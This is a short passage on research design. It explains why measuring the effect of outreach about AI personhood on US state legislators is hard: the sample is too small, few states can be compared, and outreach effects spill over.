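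Researchers could send different messages to randomly chosen legislators, but a test for a 3-point effect needs about 8,900 people, and the United States has only about 7,400 state legislators. They could instead record every bill, hearing and public statement about AI personhood in the test states. With so few states, the results would be closer to a set of case studies than to an experiment, and a bill provoked by outreach in one town would also apply to towns that had no outreach.
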